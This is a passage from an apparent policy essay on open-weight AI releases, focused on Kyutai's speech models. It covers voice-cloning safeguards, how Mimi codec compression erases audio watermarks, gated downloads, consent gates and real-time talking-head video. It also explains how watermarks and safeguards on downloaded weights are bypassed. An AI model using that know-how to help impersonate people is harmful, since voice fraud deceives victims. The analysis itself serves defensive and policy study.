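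AISI treats this gap as time to prepare, and Anthropic used it that way in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. AISI cautioned that the earlier pace of open models does not predict whether they will repeat that jump. If they do so after the usual delay, defenders will have had little more than half a year to prepare.

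Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It had said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this aim is permissive, because it would let Moonshot publish a model that matches the best closed model at hacking.

### LeCun, Schmidt and Kyutai's own position

LeCun denies that the danger is serious enough to justify restrictions. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In November 2026 he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models, and called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). He was replying to a 2023 video of Amodei telling Congress that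 nobody can monitor or take back weights after their release. LeCun's accusation concerns Amodei's motives and does not address whether released weights can be monitored or taken back.

Schmidt's position is harder to reconcile with his gift to Kyutai. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued for non-proliferation, meaning keeping AI that could help build weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments guard nuclear material. At a Washington think tank's event in May 2026, Schmidt said he disliked China's focus on promoting open-source AI because it put the technology largely beyond the control of the United States or anyone else (ifeng's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026)).

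The worry about American control, which would apply to a strong French model as much as to a Chinese one, is separate from the worry that nobody is in control. The second worry applies only to models that can do serious harm, so Schmidt can hold it and still consistently fund Kyutai's open releases while its models remain weak.

Kyutai's models currently range from about 100 million to 7 billion weights, while Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as being in the 3-trillion class, more than 400 times the size of Kyutai's largest. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a laboratory funded by one endowment is unlikely to catch up with companies that can spend as much as that endowment on a single model. Kyutai's general language models pose little marginal risk because they add almost nothing to what an attacker can already download.

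However, Kyutai's stated aim is artificial general intelligence, and its founding pledge to share the models from each project set no capability limit. If Kyutai succeeded and kept the pledge, it would publish the sort of model that Seger and colleagues wanted developers to withhold. It has more reason to consider limits on releasing speech models, because it is much closer to the leading developers in that field, and it has already withheld part of its voice-cloning work.

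## Voice cloning, where Kyutai limited its own openness

Voice cloning means generating speech in a particular person's voice from a short recording. Kyutai demonstrated it at its first public event, on 3 July 2024, at the Paris music research institute Ircam. According to Filloux, the engineers used a few sentences from an interview with Xavier Niel to generate a short speech about AI in his voice, one he could easily have given himself. Filloux thought the copy was perfect, and Niel sat beaming in the front row. Recordings of that length exist for almost every politician and executive, and for anyone who posts videos online. Kyutai has since changed its policy on how much of this ability to release.

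### What Kyutai tested before releasing Moshi

Moshi speaks in a fixed voice, but it was trained on millions of hours of other people's speech, so it could in principle start to imitate someone else's voice. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) tested for this in the paper *Moshi* by generating 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. A speaker-recognition model compared Moshi's later segments with an early segment from each speaker. Moshi sounded more like its own earlier voice in 10,249 segments, or 98.7%, and more like its partner in the other 133. The researchers achieved this consistency simply by training Moshi to answer in the same voice every time.

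This is reassuring about accidental imitation, but anyone with the weights and the fine-tuning code could deliberately train Moshi on dialogues in another voice.

A model can also reproduce a real person's voice by repeating a recording from its training data. The researchers picked the most frequently repeated long segment in the data and counted how often Moshi generated it. When given the first three seconds, an early version completed the segment at least 98% of the time. After the researchers removed duplicates from the data, the model never completed it, but they tested only that segment.

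They also scored the text of Moshi's answers on ALERT, a safety benchmark covering subjects such as hate, weapons and self-harm. Moshi scored 83.05 (higher is safer), against 99.18 for GPT-4, and came eighth of eleven models. The researchers pointed out that large companies can afford far more private testing and feedback. But Llama 2, another open-weight model, scored 99.98, so openness did not prevent a high score. Their conclusion that Moshi was "not generating toxic content" is too strong for a score of 83.

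### The watermark that Kyutai's codec erased

The researchers also wanted a way to recognise Moshi's speech as machine-made. For the online demo, which ran on machines they could access, they could index the generated audio and check suspicious recordings against it. They could not do this for copies of Moshi on other people's computers, so they tried a watermark, a hidden signal in the audio that a detector can find.

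Défossez and colleagues tested AudioSeal, an open-source watermarking tool from Meta, on 1,000 pieces of generated speech. For ten seconds of audio, the average detection score was 0.9999 with the watermark and 0.0855 without it. Added noise lowered the score for marked audio to 0.7093. But when they passed the marked audio through Mimi, Moshi's codec, the score fell to 0.0805, and the detector could no longer distinguish marked speech from unmarked speech.

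A codec is a program that compresses sound and then reconstructs it, as MP3 software does. Mimi compresses much harder than MP3. It describes each second of speech with 100 tokens, each with 2,048 possible values, for a total of 1,100 bits. An ordinary uncompressed recording at the same sampling rate takes about 384,000 bits per second. To fit speech into so few bits, Mimi keeps only what it needs to rebuild natural-sounding speech, so it discards a good watermark, which is inaudible by design.

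The researchers then tried to put the watermark in the tokens themselves by nudging the model towards certain choices as it generated speech. This works for text because the detector reads the same tokens that the model wrote. An audio detector has to turn sound back into tokens, and many of them come out different. Mimi uses eight tokens for each short slice of sound. When unaltered audio was turned back into tokens, the first of the eight matched the original 77% of the time and the last only 30%. The researchers called the attempt a negative result. They also warned that a watermark may be trivial to remove once people can download the model, as it was for users of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

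### A voice model with one part missing

In July 2025 Kyutai released Kyutai TTS 1.6B, a text-to-speech model for English and French. The full system can imitate a voice from a ten-second recording. One component, the voice embedding model, turns the recording into a set of numbers that describes the voice, and the main model speaks in a voice that matches those numbers. Kyutai published the main model but withheld the cloning capability "to prevent abuse". Users could choose from hundreds of voices drawn from speech datasets and volunteers, but they couldn't add their own.

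In the model card, Kyutai explained why it had not relied on a watermark instead. Users can easily turn off the watermark in an open-source model, and in Kyutai's early experiments, passing audio through Mimi removed every watermark that existing text-to-speech systems used.

Withholding the voice embedding model was an exception to Kyutai's founding pledge to share the models from each project. The exception was well designed, though, because it removed one dangerous ability and left the rest of the system free for anyone to use, even commercially. A missing component is also harder to get around than a trained refusal, which a little fine-tuning can undo. Someone could train a replacement, but that would probably take more skill and computing power than most fraudsters have.

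The restriction also affected people with good reasons to clone a voice. Kyutai helped build Invincible Voice, an open-source tool that uses its speech models to help people with Charcot's disease (ALS), many of whom lose the ability to speak. A person with ALS could not use the public version of TTS 1.6B to clone their own voice at home. They could donate a recording, but Kyutai would then add their voice to a public collection, where strangers could use it too.

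### How much would the missing part have added?

Kyutai compared its model with several rivals on 15 news articles in each language. The results allow a rough test of marginal risk. Speaker similarity measures how close the generated voice is to the original recording, and word error rate measures how often the speech departs from the script.

| Model | Similarity, English | Word errors, English | Similarity, French | Word errors, French | Public weights in July 2025 |
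|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSM | 82.5 | 5.47% | No score | No score | Yes |
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | 77.1 | 2.82% | 78.7 | 3.29% | Yes, without cloning |
| Chatterbox | 70.3 | 5.47% | No score | No score | Yes |
| Dia | 69.7 | 4.16% | 61.1 | 14.69% | Yes |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 57.4 | 3.1% | 63.8 | 2.75% | No |

The case for withholding Kyutai's component looks weak in English. Anyone could already download CSM, Chatterbox or Dia and copy a voice from a recording. CSM's copies were closer to the original than Kyutai's (82.5 points against 77.1), so Kyutai's component would have added nothing for someone who wanted the best English likeness.

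In French, a release would have added a lot. Dia was the only downloadable rival with a French score, and it got about one word in seven wrong. Kyutai's similarity score was 17.6 points higher than Dia's and 14.9 points higher than that of ElevenLabs, a commercial service. This difference between the languages is the best argument for Kyutai's decision, because French speakers would have been the people most exposed to a new French cloning tool, but Kyutai did not mention it when explaining the decision.

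Similarity scores are only a rough guide to harm. A program calculates them by comparing recordings, but a parent who hears what sounds like their frightened child has to judge the voice over the phone in a few seconds. If several models can already fool a parent under those conditions, a ten-point difference in score hardly matters.

Speed might matter more. Kyutai TTS starts speaking 220 milliseconds after it receives the first words, and in Kyutai's own deployment one graphics processor handled 32 requests at once with a delay of 350 milliseconds, which would help someone run many live phone calls. A proper estimate would also require counting how often criminals use cloned voices and how many of those voices come from open models instead of paid services. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) gives a real example of misuse, in which automated calls imitated Joe Biden.

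### Pocket TTS and its gate

Kyutai released voice cloning after all on 13 January 2026. Its new model, Pocket TTS, has only 100 million weights and runs on a laptop CPU, generating speech about six times faster than real time on a recent MacBook Air. It can copy a voice from any audio file, and Kyutai advertised it as "a tiny TTS with any voice you like". By May it supported six languages.

Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* documentation doesn't explain the change. The most likely explanation is that cloning tools had become so common that withholding one more no longer seemed to protect anyone. A commercial motive is less likely because a free cloning model competes, if anything, with the speech products of Kyutai's spin-off, Gradium.

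Mistral AI, by contrast, withheld voice cloning from a public release two months later. Its model Voxtral TTS can copy a voice from three seconds of audio, according to *Voxtral TTS* (2026). But the public weights lack the encoder that processes a recording, as vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* explains, so people who download the model can use only preset voices. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reported that custom voices were available only through Mistral's own platform. Kyutai had withheld much the same part in 2025, but Mistral could charge for what it withheld, so withholding a component does not prove that a developer is being cautious.

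For Pocket TTS, Kyutai restricted access to voice cloning instead of withholding it. To download the cloning version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users must log in, share their contact details and accept a list of prohibited uses. The list includes "voice impersonation or cloning without explicit and lawful consent", fraudulent calls, disinformation and harassment. Kyutai also offers a version without cloning. At one point, its *Text-To-Speech* collection on Hugging Face showed about 32,600 downloads of the cloning version and 35,800 of the other. Many users apparently didn't need cloning or didn't want to meet the conditions for access.

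The gate probably deters some people who would misuse the model on impulse, and it gives Kyutai a record of who has accepted the terms. However, users vouch for the speaker's consent themselves, and nobody contacts the speaker. The weights' CC-BY licence also permits redistribution, and third parties do redistribute them, so the gate does not control who has the model.

Kyutai doesn't seem to apply the consent rule strictly even to projects it promotes. In the code repository, Kyutai lists projects that use Pocket TTS, including a modification for the game *Hogwarts Legacy* that lets players talk to any named character "with their original voice". Real actors voiced the characters, and Kyutai does not mention whether they consented.

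### Can an open model have prohibited uses?

Developers argued about these terms on the forum Hacker News, in the thread *Pocket TTS* (pain_perdu, 2026). Some thought the code's MIT licence, which allows use "without restriction", plainly contradicted a list of prohibited uses. Others replied that the MIT licence covers only the code, not the weights. That is correct, but the conflict remains because the weights' CC-BY licence also allows use for any purpose.

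The prohibitions are only a request unless they are legally binding, in which case Pocket TTS fails the Open Source Initiative's definition, as Hibiki-Zero does. Kyutai would like the model to be both open and restricted, but its terms leave a court to decide whether the prohibitions are binding.

In practice the answer matters less than it might seem from the forum argument. Fraud, harassment and libel are already illegal in most countries, so for those uses the list mostly repeats the law. It goes further in a few cases, such as cloning someone's voice without permission for satire, which one developer thought was probably valid. The terms may do more to protect Kyutai than to protect people whose voices are copied, because they end by disclaiming all liability for forbidden uses. Kyutai could settle the legal question by writing the restrictions into the licence and no longer calling the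 model open source, but it would still have to find the people who broke the rules.

### A watermark that survives the codec

Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, largely solved the technical problem that Kyutai could not overcome in 2024. Their watermark, Redwing, works on Moshi without retraining. They first ran 20 hours of recorded speech through Mimi and counted which tokens turned into which others. A token usually turned into one of a few others that sounded similar. They therefore gave similar values to tokens that often replace each other, so that a swap barely affects the watermark.

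When Moshi chooses its next token, it gives every candidate a score. Redwing adjusts that score slightly:

new score = old score + strength × sign × value of the token

The sign switches between +1 and −1 in a pattern set by a secret key. Moshi is more likely to choose tokens with high values when the sign is +1 and tokens with low values when it is −1. The detector turns the audio back into tokens and checks whether their values rise and fall with the secret pattern. Matches and mismatches roughly cancel out in unmarked speech, but matches add up in marked speech, so longer recordings are easier to identify.

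After eight passes through Mimi, Redwing's detector still recognised 80.7% of Moshi's marked answers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. For KGW, an older method that also marks tokens, the figure was 8.3%. Redwing affected speech quality about as much as KGW. It also worked on two text-to-speech models, with detection rates of 84.7% and 99.8% after eight passes through their own codecs. A 1% false-alarm rate is high for checking large amounts of audio, since a platform that scanned a million unmarked clips would wrongly flag about 10,000.

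Redwing deals with only one of Kyutai's two objections to watermarks. Whoever runs the model adds the mark during generation, so someone who has downloaded the weights can skip that step. Redwing would therefore be useful for Kyutai's online demos, or for a company selling speech over the internet, but it cannot identify a fraudster who runs Pocket TTS at home. Défossez and colleagues had pointed to a more promising approach for open models, which is to train the model on watermarked audio so that it learns to produce the mark itself. There would then be no separate step to skip, although further training might still weaken the mark.

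### Asking the speaker

In October 2025, Hugging Face proposed a different kind of check, a "voice consent gate" that requires permission from the person whose voice is being copied rather than from the user. A language model writes a new sentence in which the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the model. The speaker reads it into a microphone, and speech-recognition software checks the words. If they match, the system uses that recording to clone the voice. An old interview, like the one Kyutai used for Niel, would not work because it would lack the new sentence.

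Hugging Face acknowledged that someone could use another cloning tool to fake the consent recording. That is a serious weakness now that such tools are free. The check also works only where the operator controls the software, because anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

Kyutai was well placed to use a consent gate in 2025, when it still had the only copy of the voice embedding model. It could have run the model on its own server, asked each speaker to read a new sentence, and sent back a private embedding for use with the open model. A patient losing their speech could then have kept their own voice without donating it to the public, while a fraudster would have had to fake the consent recording. Now that Pocket TTS can clone voices on any laptop, such a gate would protect far fewer people.

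### AURA

In late 2026 Kyutai extended its work from voices to faces with AURA, which generates video of a talking head from speech. Kyutai released the weights of two versions along with 30,000 synthetic videos. The smaller version generates 20.7 frames a second on a single graphics processor, and the video plays at 16, so it can keep up with a live conversation. The larger one makes sharper video but generates only 9.7 frames a second. In the paper's abstract, Kyutai says the release is meant to support reproducibility and further research, and does not mention a watermark, gated access or limits on use.

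AURA probably adds little risk for video prepared in advance. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026) released two models that turn one picture and a speech recording into a talking video. The larger has 21 billion weights, about four times as many as AURA's larger version. AURA's main contribution is speed, which matters most for impersonating someone on a live video call.

*No Distillation Needed* (2026), by another team, is more open about this problem and acknowledges that generating talking heads in real time makes misuse easier. The team's model produces only facial expressions and head movements, so a user needs separate software to turn these into a realistic video, whereas AURA produces the video itself.

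Kyutai's 2025 approach to voices would have suited AURA well. Kyutai could have published the larger version, which seems too slow for a live call on one processor, and offered the fast one only through a service that checked for consent. Researchers would still have had a model to study, and Kyutai would have withheld only the version best suited to live impersonation.
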